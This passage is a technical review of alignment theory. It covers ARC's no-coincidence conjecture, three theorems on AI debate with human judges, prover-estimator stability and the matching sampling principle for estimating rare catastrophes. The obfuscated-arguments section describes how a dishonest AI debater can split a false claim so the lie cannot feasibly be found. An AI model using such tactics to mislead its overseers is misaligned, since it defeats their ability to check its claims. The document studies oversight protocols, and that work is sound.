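Most complexity theorists reject that equation. The conjecture's proponents do too, but they believe the 99% version because it is far easier to predict what typical objects look like than what all objects look like. For example, nearly every string of a million random bits has between 49% and 51% zeros, but a string of all ones has none. A verifier that may be wrong about 1% of random circuits only has to find, with the help of π, some feature that random circuits lack, which can be easier than deciding whether a circuit has P. It can, for instance, count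 the kinds of gates and accept any circuit with a very unusual mixture. The hard cases are circuits that have P but look random in every simple respect.

V must also accept some circuits that lack P. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. For n = 10, whether an input that ends in ten zeros is a hit depends only on its middle ten bits. That leaves 1,024 cases instead of about a million, with one expected hit instead of 1,024, and the chance of no hits is about 37%. V has to accept the 37% that have P. If nothing else distinguishes these circuits, V must accept them on the grounds that the first ten bits never change, so it will accept the other 63% too. V can still meet the conjecture's requirement on random circuits, because circuits of this kind are a tiny fraction of them.

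In this example, the explanation raises the chance that the circuit has P from one in 10⁴⁴⁵ to about one in three. Having P would then be unremarkable, but the explanation does not prove that the circuit has it. The Alignment Research Center compares V to a checker for heuristic arguments, which make a claim plausible without proving it. V is held to a lower standard of soundness than a proof checker, which must never accept a false claim.

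Requirement (a) is still worst-case, and this is the part of the conjecture people are most likely to doubt. Researchers who sampled small reversible circuits with P could usually see from the gates why P held. But that evidence is about typical small circuits, while (a) covers every circuit with P, including any designed to hide their structure. Weakening (a) to "most circuits with P" would make the conjecture easier to believe but less useful, because a trained network is not a random draw from any simple distribution over circuits.

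### Which circuits the 99% covers

Readers of the conjecture disagreed about whether V should reject 99% of all random circuits or 99% of those that lack P. The first version implies the second, because if V accepts at most 1% of all random circuits, it also accepts at most 1% of those that lack P. The reverse does not hold. Let α be the share of random circuits that have P, all of which V must accept. If α were 2%, the first version would be false, but the second could still be true. Even if α is 0.5%, a V that accepts 1% of the circuits that lack P accepts about 1.5% of all random circuits, slightly more than the first version allows.

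Raising 99% to 100% makes sense only in the version restricted to circuits that lack P. A random draw has a small chance of producing the circuit that flips every bit, and V has to accept that circuit because it has P.

The conjecture's proponents accept either version. They expect α to shrink towards zero as n grows, and they would abandon the conjecture if it didn't, because P would no longer be an outrageous coincidence. A short calculation suggests they are right about α. Suppose that the outputs for any two inputs are nearly independent, a much weaker assumption than that the whole circuit behaves like a random shuffle. At n = 10, the number of hits then has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 32, so a circuit with no hits is 32 standard deviations below the mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most one circuit in 32² = 1,024 can be that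 far from the mean. In general, α is at most about 1/2ⁿ. This bound is far weaker than e^−1024, but it is enough to make the two versions nearly the same for large n.

### Raising the 99%

The figure of 99% is arbitrary, and it might be possible to convert a verifier with a 1% error rate into a better one. Suppose that V accepts every circuit with P and 1% of the random circuits that lack it. Call the circuits in that 1% mistakes. Every mistake has short evidence that it is one, consisting of a hit, which shows that the circuit lacks P, and a π that V accepts. Deciding whether a circuit is a mistake is therefore in NP. Deciding whether a circuit lacks P is as hard as any problem in NP, so there is a polynomial-time procedure f that converts a circuit D into a circuit f(D) that lacks P exactly when D is a mistake.

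The improved verifier takes two explanations, one for D and one for f(D), and accepts only if V accepts both. If D has P, it is not a mistake, so f(D) also has P and V accepts both. If D is a mistake, f(D) lacks P, so V may still reject the explanation for f(D).

The second chance helps only if V sometimes rejects f(D). The argument therefore needs an extra assumption, roughly that one can always choose f so that V rejects f(D) for at least a fixed fraction δ of the mistakes. With δ = 0.1, each round removes a tenth of the remaining mistakes, and 22 rounds reduce the error rate from 1% to below 0.1%.

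The assumption is open to doubt because the guarantee about V concerns random circuits, and f(D) need not look random. For example, the construction C′ above leaves two thirds of its bits alone. A verifier that accepts every circuit with that much visible structure would accept every C′, so the second check would never catch a mistake. A different f might scramble its output enough to avoid this, but nobody has shown that such an f exists.

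The running time also grows quickly. If f can square a circuit's size, 22 rounds can raise that size to the power 2²², about four million. The verifier would still run in polynomial time, but it would be too slow to use.

The running time added by each round of amplification cannot always be small unless NP = coNP. At n = 20 there are about e^129,000 equally likely random circuits, so an error rate below e^−129,000 means no errors. At δ = 0.1, getting the error rate that low takes about 1.2 million rounds, and the required number of rounds grows only polynomially with n. If each round added a fixed amount to the running time, amplification would give a polynomial-time verifier that is never wrong about these circuits. A strong form of the amplification argument would therefore make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which it was designed to avoid.

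### What it would take to settle the conjecture

Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture since 2025. Its proponents say that many theoretical computer scientists expect it to be false, but refuting it would be a major result. If NP = coNP, a verifier without mistakes exists and, provided α is small, the conjecture is true. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, which implies P ≠ NP.

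The conjecture may also be unprovable. The Alignment Research Center thinks that, if true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because the center expects that nobody can rule out that some circuit has P by chance. The center still thinks researchers could realistically find a particular V that very likely works.

One objection starts from a theorem of Gödel's, which implies that some short true statements have only astronomically long proofs. Critics argue that, among so many unexplained truths, some must be outrageous coincidences. Proponents reply that a reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic explanation for this bias, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.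 This reply defends the informal principle better than it defends the conjecture, because the conjecture requires V to be one fixed algorithm, and a critic can ask why a single algorithm should recognise every kind of heuristic reason.

The order of the quantifiers makes the conjecture hard to disprove directly. A critic cannot refute it just by presenting a strange family of circuits and proving that they all have P. If the argument gives a short formal proof for each circuit, V can be a program that checks formal proofs, with the proof as π. Any counterexamples must be circuits that have P without a short proof of it, and the critic would have to show indirectly that no possible V works for all of them.

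A specific V is easier to test, but only for whether it accepts too many random circuits. If someone draws 1,000 random circuits and finds an accepted π for 50 of them, V almost certainly accepts more than 1%, and anyone can confirm this by running V on the 50 explanations. To show that V wrongly rejects a circuit with P, someone must establish that the circuit has no hits and that no π works, and neither fact has an obvious short check.

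### A version about transformers

The conjecture is about circuits without hits, but the Alignment Research Center wants to explain why a network has low loss, the average error of its predictions. One response to the conjecture proposed stating it directly about networks. In this sketch, a computable process generates text that is more regular than random characters. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has the property if its average loss on this text is low. The claim is that some polynomial-time V accepts every such transformer when given a suitable π of polynomial length, while for 99% of random transformers no π makes V accept.

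π can specify the texts on which V tests the transformer. A transformer with a low average loss must do at least as well as its average on some text, so an acceptable choice always exists. V could not use a few fixed texts instead, because the transformer might do badly on those and well on average. A transformer with random weights, initialised in the usual way, gives every possible next word-piece about the same probability, so its loss is high on every text and no π can make V accept it.

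For transformers initialised like this, the sketch is trivially true, and the "explanation" is just a text that the network predicts well. The circuit version avoids this problem because its property is that something never happens, which no small sample can establish. A closer counterpart for networks would be the claim that a transformer never produces a certain harmful output. That claim is nearer to the rare failures that worry safety researchers, but further from the low loss that the conjecture was supposed to help explain.

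Even in the circuit version, the conjecture does not require V's reasons for accepting to amount to an explanation. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges this, and thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons. The conjecture also does not guarantee that anyone can find π. An explanation might exist but take longer to find than testing every input, which would be too late to help a developer. The later matching sampling principle makes the comparison with random testing explicit.

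## Limits on computation: three theorems about AI debate

The no-coincidence conjecture limits how long the verifier may run and how long π may be, but not the computation used to find π. In theorems about AI debate, limits on computation determine whether exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, which is the intuition behind debate. If it is, a judge can trust the outcome when two much stronger AI systems argue opposite sides of a question.

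Developers want this to be true because they train AI systems partly on human ratings, and some work is too long or too technical for a person to rate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one system writes a large change to a program and another, the critic, looks for faults in it. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function's steps and cites a software library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version of the library differs from the documented one. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

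### Debaters without limits

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate and proved the first theorem about it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm that returns true or false. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in P, and with evidence from one debater, Alice, it can answer those in NP. If an opponent, Bob, can reply, Alice should win when there is an argument that keeps the judge on her side for every reply Bob could make. Each further round adds another "there is" and another "for every". With polynomially many rounds, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on running time.

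- *Unbounded debate*: for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play by both debaters, over polynomially many steps, leads to the correct verdict.

PSPACE contains both NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists believe it is much larger than either. One problem in PSPACE is deciding who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play, which a judge can settle by scoring the finished game.

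It also includes questions about how many primes there are below a number x. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than the true figure. Bob asks how many lie in each half of the range. Her two answers must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 halvings only one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice gives the true figure, she can give the true count for every half. For a 100-digit x the debate needs at most 333 halvings.

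The general proof uses a similar idea. An algorithm with S bits of memory can run for roughly 2ˢ steps before it repeats itself. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after about S halvings the judge checks the single step that remains.

But Bob has to know which half to dispute. If the debate is about the number of primes below a 100-digit number, he needs an exact count that no known method could finish. The theorem assumes he can do it anyway, because optimal play puts no limit on the debaters' computation.

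### Flaws that neither debater can find

When debaters have limited computation, a dishonest one can, with little computation, break a false claim into parts such that both debaters know some part is false but neither can feasibly find out which. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after running into it in debates between people.

In one of her examples, x is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to learn almost at once that she is wrong, but the test does not reveal a factor. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which unless he can factor x, and RSA encryption relies on the belief that nobody can do that efficiently. If he picks a range at random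 in each round, his chance of ending at a factor is less than one in 10⁵⁹⁰.

Here telling the lie takes almost no computation and exposing it is infeasible, so the original intuition is false for these rules and budgets. *Unbounded debate* is still true, because there Bob can factor x.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits how much computation the honest debater can use. It also changes how the theorem represents human judgement, treating it as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. This matters because many theorems about checking proofs fail with an oracle. For example, a theorem from the early 1990s shows that a single all-powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer to a PSPACE question, but this is false in general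 when the computation can consult an oracle. Having two provers compete makes up for some of the loss.

- *Doubly-efficient debate*: for every problem that an algorithm with access to human judgement can decide in time T using memory S, there are an honest strategy for each debater and a verifier such that, for every input and every opponent, the honest side wins. The honest strategies take time of order T log T and the verifier of order S log T, and the number of human judgements the verifier needs is a constant.

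The theorem holds for every input and every opponent, including opponents with unlimited computing time. If human judgement is partly random, the honest side wins only with some fixed probability above one half, and repeating the debate raises that probability. The researchers also used Lean to check the main theorem for random judgements.

The proof works because an honest debater has carried out the whole computation and can check each of the opponent's statements against its own record. When they differ, the honest debater says which half of the remaining steps contains the earliest difference. Twenty halvings narrow a million steps to one, and if that step involves human judgement, the verifier asks a person about it. Extra computing power doesn't help a liar, because the honest debater knows the correct result of every step.

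An agreed procedure fixes the steps, so Alice can no longer hide a flaw by choosing an awkward way to break down the problem. If that procedure is an efficient primality test, Bob can run it and find her false step. If it tries every possible factor, T is astronomically large, and so is the amount of computation the honest debater is allowed.

The researchers extend the result to problems where Alice proposes a solution that people could verify with polynomially many judgements. Their example is a long legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. A human rater would see only a small number of sentences, which doesn't grow with the length of the contract. The debaters must still predict how people would judge every other sentence. In training they do this using what they have already learned about human judgement, so only the verifier's questions take up people's time.

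The theorem applies only if somebody can write out the complete argument in steps that people can judge. For code, a programmer would have to document every piece so fully that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism. The theorem does not cover cases where a model reaches correct conclusions that it cannot spell out.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes Bob and shows that one prover is enough in some cases, such as when the result is still correct even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the debate the judge must read.

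### An opponent who only estimates

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2025, again lets Alice break claims down as she likes. Bob only has to say how probable each part is, and no longer has to find her mistake.

Alice first answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice then breaks the question into q subclaims, with an agreed rule for combining their answers, such as "all of them" or "most of them". Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which subclaims are true, and this implies a probability for the main claim. If Alice has correctly said whether his earlier probability was too high or too low, she earns a reward proportional to the difference between the two. She then picks a subclaim, and the process repeats. After d rounds, a person judges the final subclaim.

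- *Prover-estimator debate*, completeness: if, for nearly all questions, an honest Alice can break the question down stably and answer every subclaim correctly, then she has a strategy that, on nearly all questions, earns an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against every Bob, however powerful.
- *Prover-estimator debate*, soundness: for every Alice, there is a Bob with a comparable computing budget who limits her average reward to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, where c is the share of questions she answers correctly.

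The number ρ measures stability, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. The theorem covers questions whose "yes" and "no" answers both have proofs that can be verified in polynomial time with human judgements. With ρ = 4 and d = 2, an honest Alice earns at least 1/64, about 0.016. If she answers only 70% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her to about 0.011 plus η, so honesty earns her more if η is small enough.

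In doubly-efficient debate, one honest strategy for Bob beats every Alice, but prover-estimator debate reverses the order of the quantifiers, so Bob's strategy may depend on Alice's. His strategy limits her reward only on average over questions, so he may lose on a particular one. Because Alice commits first and Bob responds, an arrangement game theorists call a Stackelberg game, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice. They prove that at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where neither player can gain much by changing, the share of wrong answers is below 5ε, provided that Alice's breakdowns meet the conditions on all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions.

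The soundness proof shows that some small Bob gives probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth. It starts with a Bob who gives every combination of answers equal probability. If a test within Alice's abilities can distinguish his estimates from the true answers, the proof shifts the estimates in the direction that the test indicates. Each shift makes enough progress that the process must end after a limited number of them, so the final Bob is not much larger than Alice, and she cannot reliably guess the direction of his errors. This procedure proves that such a Bob exists, but nobody could run it in practice because every shift requires the true answers.

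Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says each is 90% likely to be true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, in which case his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point.

Whether Bob's computing budget is "comparable" depends heavily on q, the number of subclaims per round. Bob's size grows in proportion to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 with two subclaims per round but over a billion with ten, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant.

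### Stable and unstable arguments

Suppose the answers to the subclaims are drawn from a joint distribution, and each is wrong with probability at most ε. A breakdown is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such distribution, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Suppose 66 of the 99 papers about a drug support it, and we conclude that most of them do. This conclusion is false only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. The worst distribution of errors always makes a random 17 of them wrong. Each paper is then wrong with probability 17/66, about 26%, and the conclusion is wrong every time, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If each paper has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion is wrong at most 3.9% of the time, however the errors are related.

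If only 50 of the 99 papers support the drug, one mistake is enough to overturn the conclusion. If exactly one of those 50 papers, chosen at random, is always wrong, each has a 2% chance of error and the conclusion has a 100% chance, so ρ is 50. A 1% chance of error per paper could now make the conclusion wrong half the time. A proof with 50 steps, all of which must be right, also has ρ = 50.

The same claim can have both kinds of argument. Suppose Alice argues that a number x is prime by dividing its possible factors into ten ranges and stating that each range contains no factor. All ten statements must be true, so ρ is 10. She can do better with the Miller–Rabin test, which checks x using a second number. A prime passes for every choice of second number, while an odd composite above 9 passes for at most a quarter of them. Alice could claim that x passes for most of 99 second numbers that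 someone else has drawn at random. If x is prime, it passes for all 99, so reversing the majority takes 50 errors and ρ is just under 2.

Stability protects an honest Alice from a lying Bob. Suppose ρ = 4 and d = 2, and Alice's answer is correct. An honest Bob gives her 1/64. A lying Bob keeps that 1/64 by saying at the start that her answer has probability zero. From then on, he loses 1/16 for each unit of inconsistency in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and 1 when the person judges.

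If Bob gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, his estimate for the main claim jumps from 0 to 1 and he loses 1/16. To avoid this, he must give probabilities that are off by at least 1/4 for some subclaims. Alice picks one of those, and Bob must again either correct the error or hide it. If he corrects it, he loses 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. If he hides it, his probability for some smaller subclaim must be off by at least 1/16, and he loses 1/16 when the person judges. Whenever he stops lying, he has lost at least 1/16 to save 1/64.

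If Alice's first breakdown has ρ = 50 while the rewards are still set for ρ = 4, Bob can keep the main claim at zero with errors of only 1/50 on the subclaims. He then tells the truth in the next round and loses 1/4 × 1/50 = 1/200, which is less than the 1/64 he saved. An honest Alice can thus fall short of her guaranteed reward even though her argument was correct, because small errors on the subclaims can change its conclusion.

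Soundness holds without stability, so when an argument is unstable the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability requirement by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements.

### Independent evidence and shared mistakes

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the original 2025 version, described stability more strictly. If Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. To argue that such breakdowns exist, the summary used a voting construction that goes back to John von Neumann. Alice supports a claim with several pieces of evidence and takes the majority. If there are eleven pieces and each is independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 0.03%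 of the time.

The construction assumes independence, and Brown-Cohen and Irving listed as an open problem whether stable arguments exist under weaker assumptions. They also asked whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell whether they were independent.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post, works out what can go wrong. Its author writes that nobody who works on debate has checked it and that the concern is not new. Suppose all the evidence rests on one assumption that fails 10% of the time. Each piece is still wrong 10% of the time, so checking pieces one by one reveals nothing unusual. But the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, however many pieces there are. Even if the correlation between every two pieces is only 0.01, the evidence is never worth more than about 100 independent pieces.

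This part of the analysis is correct, but the post is wrong to argue that such a shared failure is the worst case. Suppose that 18.3% of the time, some flaw spoils six of the eleven pieces, chosen at random. Each piece is still wrong 10% of the time (18.3% × 6/11), but the majority is wrong 18.3% of the time. No pattern can do worse, because on average 1.1 pieces are wrong, so six or more can be wrong at most 1.1/6 = 18.3% of the time.

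The current definition of stability measures that worst case. According to a footnote in the 2026 version of the paper, the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error caused by the way it defined stability. The old definition bounded the chance of error in each subclaim conditional on others, while the new one bounds only each subclaim's overall chance of error. The new definition therefore includes cases where an error in one subclaim guarantees an error in the next, which the old one excluded. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error.

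Under the new definition, a unanimous vote of eleven is stable with ρ = 11/6, without any independence assumption. The paper no longer uses the voting construction, and the post's objection applies only to the older version. But the new definition allows errors to grow from one level to the next. Eleven subclaims that Bob believes at 90% guarantee only about 82% for the main claim, not 95%.

### How much the 2025 result settles

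In a comment on the summary, Barnes wrote that the technical work impressed her but that she did not think it should change anyone's view much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She found the paper's title a bit misleading. She argued that a protocol can always be sound by rejecting every argument that might hide a flaw, and that the hard part is accepting honest arguments that look similar. She said the new protocol did not solve the examples in her original post. She read the 2025 definition of stability as ruling out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that depends on every step.

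Irving agreed with her assessment. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked what she meant. He suggested that the result should be significant news to most people who knew about the problem, because they had not seen it as one of completeness alone. The disagreement is partly about what the problem was. The theorem solves it for this protocol if the problem was that a liar could force an honest opponent to do an infeasible computation. If the problem was that honest debaters who know the answer still can't convince the judge, the theorem covers only debaters with a stable argument.

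How often such arguments exist is an empirical question. Pfau proposed testing this with questions such as whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, where the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. It is unclear what independent evidence for an answer to such a question would look like.

The requirement that Alice can answer her own subclaims is also needed. Irving pointed out that without it, one could rewrite a problem algebraically so that every claim had plenty of independent evidence, and therefore a stable argument. The stability condition would then exclude nothing, even though the subclaims might be impossible for either debater to answer.

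Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the theorem gives both debaters the same heuristics. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could make arguments that Bob could not defend against. Comparable budgets must therefore include comparable knowledge, which developers might arrange by using the same model for both debaters.

### A guarantee for every question

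The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper expresses the belief that an average-case guarantee is necessary. In October, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gave a worst-case guarantee for the same class of problems. All four of its authors had worked on the July paper.

In their protocol, Alice states an answer for each subclaim, and Bob checks how sensitive her breakdown is at those answers. If this sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit, she loses immediately. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

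If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support the drug and the true majority is against it, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random, so he picks a false claim with probability at least 17/66. In general, when a claim is false, Bob picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so he catches the lie after d rounds with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, and about 4,700 repetitions catch a lie with probability 99%. Checking every final subclaim would mean checking 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion.

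Bob's strategy works against every Alice on every question because he only has to understand how the subclaims combine, not know which one is false. An honest Alice wins against every Bob if she has a stable breakdown and can answer the subclaims. Following the protocol honestly is best for each of them, whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on what any other protocol could achieve. Suppose the breakdown has five levels, each with a ρ of at least 4. Then even if an honest Bob helps the judge and both can see the whole breakdown, they need at least 1,004 human judgements to be right 99% of the time, whatever Alice tells them. The result assumes that the final subclaims are all different and that human judgement is a black box, which can be queried but not inspected. So within this kind of debate, a protocol that treats judgement this way needs stability. A protocol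 could do better only by using some structure in the judgements or by leaving this framework.

The table sets out the three theorems.

| | Unbounded debate (2018) | Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Prover-estimator debate (2025, corrected 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's budget | Unlimited | Polynomial time | Alice: enough to answer her own subclaims; Bob: somewhat more than Alice |
| Dishonest debater's budget | Unlimited | Unlimited | Alice: the same as an honest Alice; Bob: unlimited |
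| Judge | A polynomial-time algorithm | A fast verifier that asks for a constant number of human judgements | A polynomial-time verifier that asks for a human judgement in the last round |
| Problems covered | All of PSPACE | Problems with a complete argument, of polynomial length, that people could check | Problems whose "yes" and "no" answers both have checkable proofs, with a stable breakdown into subclaims that Alice can answer |
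| Guarantee | Optimal play gives the correct verdict on every question | One honest strategy wins against every opponent on every question | Honest answers earn Alice more on average, against a Bob who adapts to her |

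## Statements that come out true for the wrong reason: the matching sampling principle

Barnes pointed out that a debate protocol can be sound simply by rejecting every suspicious argument. Any draft of a conjecture can have a similar fault, so each draft needs to be checked for a simple construction that satisfies the wording without capturing the intuition. For one draft of the no-coincidence conjecture, this construction was a verifier that ran each circuit on seven fixed inputs. If such a construction exists, the draft is trivially true, and a proof of it is no evidence for the intuition.

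### The easy version of an Erdős problem

Mathematicians can partly automate this check. *Formal Conjectures* regularly runs theorem-proving systems on its collection, and most of the resulting proofs and disproofs reveal mistakes in the statements.

Erdős problem 124 shows how a correct proof can settle less than people first think. The problem concerns whole numbers, called bases, that are all at least 3 and for which the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem asks whether every large enough whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once. For example, 20 is 9 + 7 + 4. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave a formal version to Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, and it found a proof that Lean accepted.

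Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, wrote in the chat thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that Erdős had asked two versions of the question and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. Google DeepMind's documentation page *Erdős Problem 124* gives both formal statements. In the solved version, the powers include d⁰, so every base contributes a 1. In the version that Erdős published with three colleagues in 1996, the powers start at dᵏ for some k of at least 1, and the bases have no common factor. Without this last condition, bases that were all multiples of 3 could only produce sums that are multiples of 3.

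The extra 1s make the problem easy. List all the powers of all the bases in increasing order, and let N be any entry. For a base d, the powers before N add up to (P − 1)/(d − 1), where P ≥ N is the next power of d. Over all the bases, the entries before N therefore add up to at least N − 1. If sums of those entries make every whole number up to their total, adding N leaves no gap, so repeating the step reaches every whole number. When the powers start at d instead of 1, each base's total is lower by 1 and the argument fails. For instance, the bases 3, 4 and 7 then cannot make 5.

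Bloom speculated that Erdős had the harder version in mind and miswrote it in two problem collections in 1997, though he stressed that this was a guess. If he is right, the wording omitted the condition that the powers be greater than 1, and neither Lean nor Aristotle could have detected the omission. The formal statement also had an unintended extra hypothesis at first, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

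### A draft whose explanation can contain the answer

The Alignment Research Center applied the same check to its own central belief. Its no-coincidence conjecture concerns whether explanations exist, but it also wants a standard for how useful they should be. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each true for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately with about three million tests in total, instead of the about 10¹⁸ needed when only watching for catastrophes.

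In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, the matching sampling principle is the claim that an estimator with an explanation of a network's structure can always do at least as well as random testing that uses the same amount of computation. Let M be an architecture, the general plan of a network, and let θ be its weights. The network M_θ turns n random bits into a number, such as 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Its output has mean μ and variance σ². The parameter ε sets how accurate the estimate must be, with smaller values requiring more accuracy.

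- *First draft*: for every architecture M there is an estimator G such that, for every θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant multiple of the length of θ, such that for every ε > 0 the estimator (1) takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run M_θ 1/ε² times, (2) satisfies (G(θ, π, ε) − μ)² ≤ ε²σ², and (3) is mechanistic.

If 1/ε² is 1,000, for example, the error may be no larger than the typical error of 1,000 random tests.

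An explanation can help even with a tiny circuit. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. Each pair has probability 1/4, so if we treat the pairs as independent, we estimate an average of 1/16. The true average is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both pairs, and an explanation π can correct the estimate by including this fact.

But π can also contain just the number 1/8. For a network with yes-or-no outputs on n input bits, the average is a whole number divided by 2ⁿ, so n + 1 bits are enough to write it down exactly. G can print that number, which takes almost no time and has no error. The runtime and error conditions then hold for every θ, even though the estimator uses no information about how the network works.

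π can contain the answer because it is chosen after θ. Choosing π first would prevent this, but it would also prevent π from describing the network.

### Asking a question that the explanation cannot anticipate

The center instead repaired the draft by splitting the network's input into a context c and random bits x. We can think of c as the topic of a conversation and x as its details. G must estimate μ(c), the network's average output over x for a given c. The variance of the output over x is σ²(c).

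- *Random context*: the same as *First draft*, except that G also receives c, which is random and comes after π, and the error condition becomes: the average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² is at most ε² times the average over c of σ²(c).

The repair works only when there are many more contexts than π has room to list answers for. If c has 100 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible contexts, far too many to list. If c has only three bits, π can list all eight answers, so the statement is still trivially true for such networks.

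The statement is worst-case over networks but typical-case over contexts. It could not reasonably be worst-case over both, because a network might run its context c as a program. G would then have to predict the behaviour of the hardest program without any explanation of it, since π cannot depend on c.

The statement lets G differ between architectures, but an estimator for one suitable architecture would work for all of them. Let M be an interpreter that treats θ as a program. Any other network can be rewritten as a program only slightly longer than its parameters, so an estimator for M would cover that network too. The parameter ε is also nearly redundant. The center considers a version in which G has only as much time as one run takes, and its error may be as large as that of one random run. This version comes close to implying the full statement, because an architecture can average many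 runs internally.

Random bits are a poor model of what users type. The center answers that M can include a generator that turns random bits into realistic inputs. *Where did D go*, a forum post, objects that the generator is then part of the parameters, and because the statement is worst-case over parameters, it does not require the generator to produce the inputs that a deployed system would see. A proof of *Random context* would cover every generator, including a realistic one, but someone would still have to build the realistic one.

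The error condition is also easy to meet when catastrophes are rare. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, another forum post, points out that always guessing zero is very accurate in absolute terms when an event is very rare. Suppose a network fails on 100 inputs in a million and G has a budget of 1,000 runs. The squared error of guessing zero is 10⁻⁸, and the condition permits about 10⁻⁷. Guessing zero meets the condition for budgets up to about 10,000 runs, or up to about 10¹⁸ runs for a catastrophe with probability 10⁻¹⁸.

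So matching random testing would not by itself help a developer who worries about rare catastrophes. The center hopes that a mechanistic estimator that matches random testing on every network will do much better on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. That hope depends on the third condition.

### The undefined word

Without the word "mechanistic", the principle would be trivially true, because random testing satisfies it. G can run the network on 1/ε² random values of x and return the average, without using π. This takes exactly the permitted time, and its expected squared error equals the limit.

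Requiring G to be deterministic would not exclude this trick. If random lists of 1,000 inputs meet the error limit on average, at least one list meets it too, and π can contain that list. At 100 bits per input, the list takes 100,000 bits, much less than the parameters of a modern network take.

The Alignment Research Center has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, it means that the estimator deduces the average from the network's structure instead of inferring it from observed outputs. Suppose π gives a rough argument that the average output is 0, and G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Random sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic G should return 100/2ⁿ, about 0.0001 for n = 20, because the runs establish only those 100 outputs and there is no structural reason to treat the others as similar. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is almost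 as wrong as possible. The center believes that a short explanation of the constant output must then exist, and that G should answer 1 only if π contains it.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives a working rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to the network, its parts and anything the estimator builds from them. In the account's example, each number from 1 to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. A sampler scores m random numbers and divides their total by m. A mechanistic estimator can score the same m numbers, but it assumes the remaining scores average zero, so it divides the total by 2³⁰. If 1,000 numbers have a total score of 40, the sampler's estimate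 is 0.04 and the mechanistic estimate is about 0.00000004.

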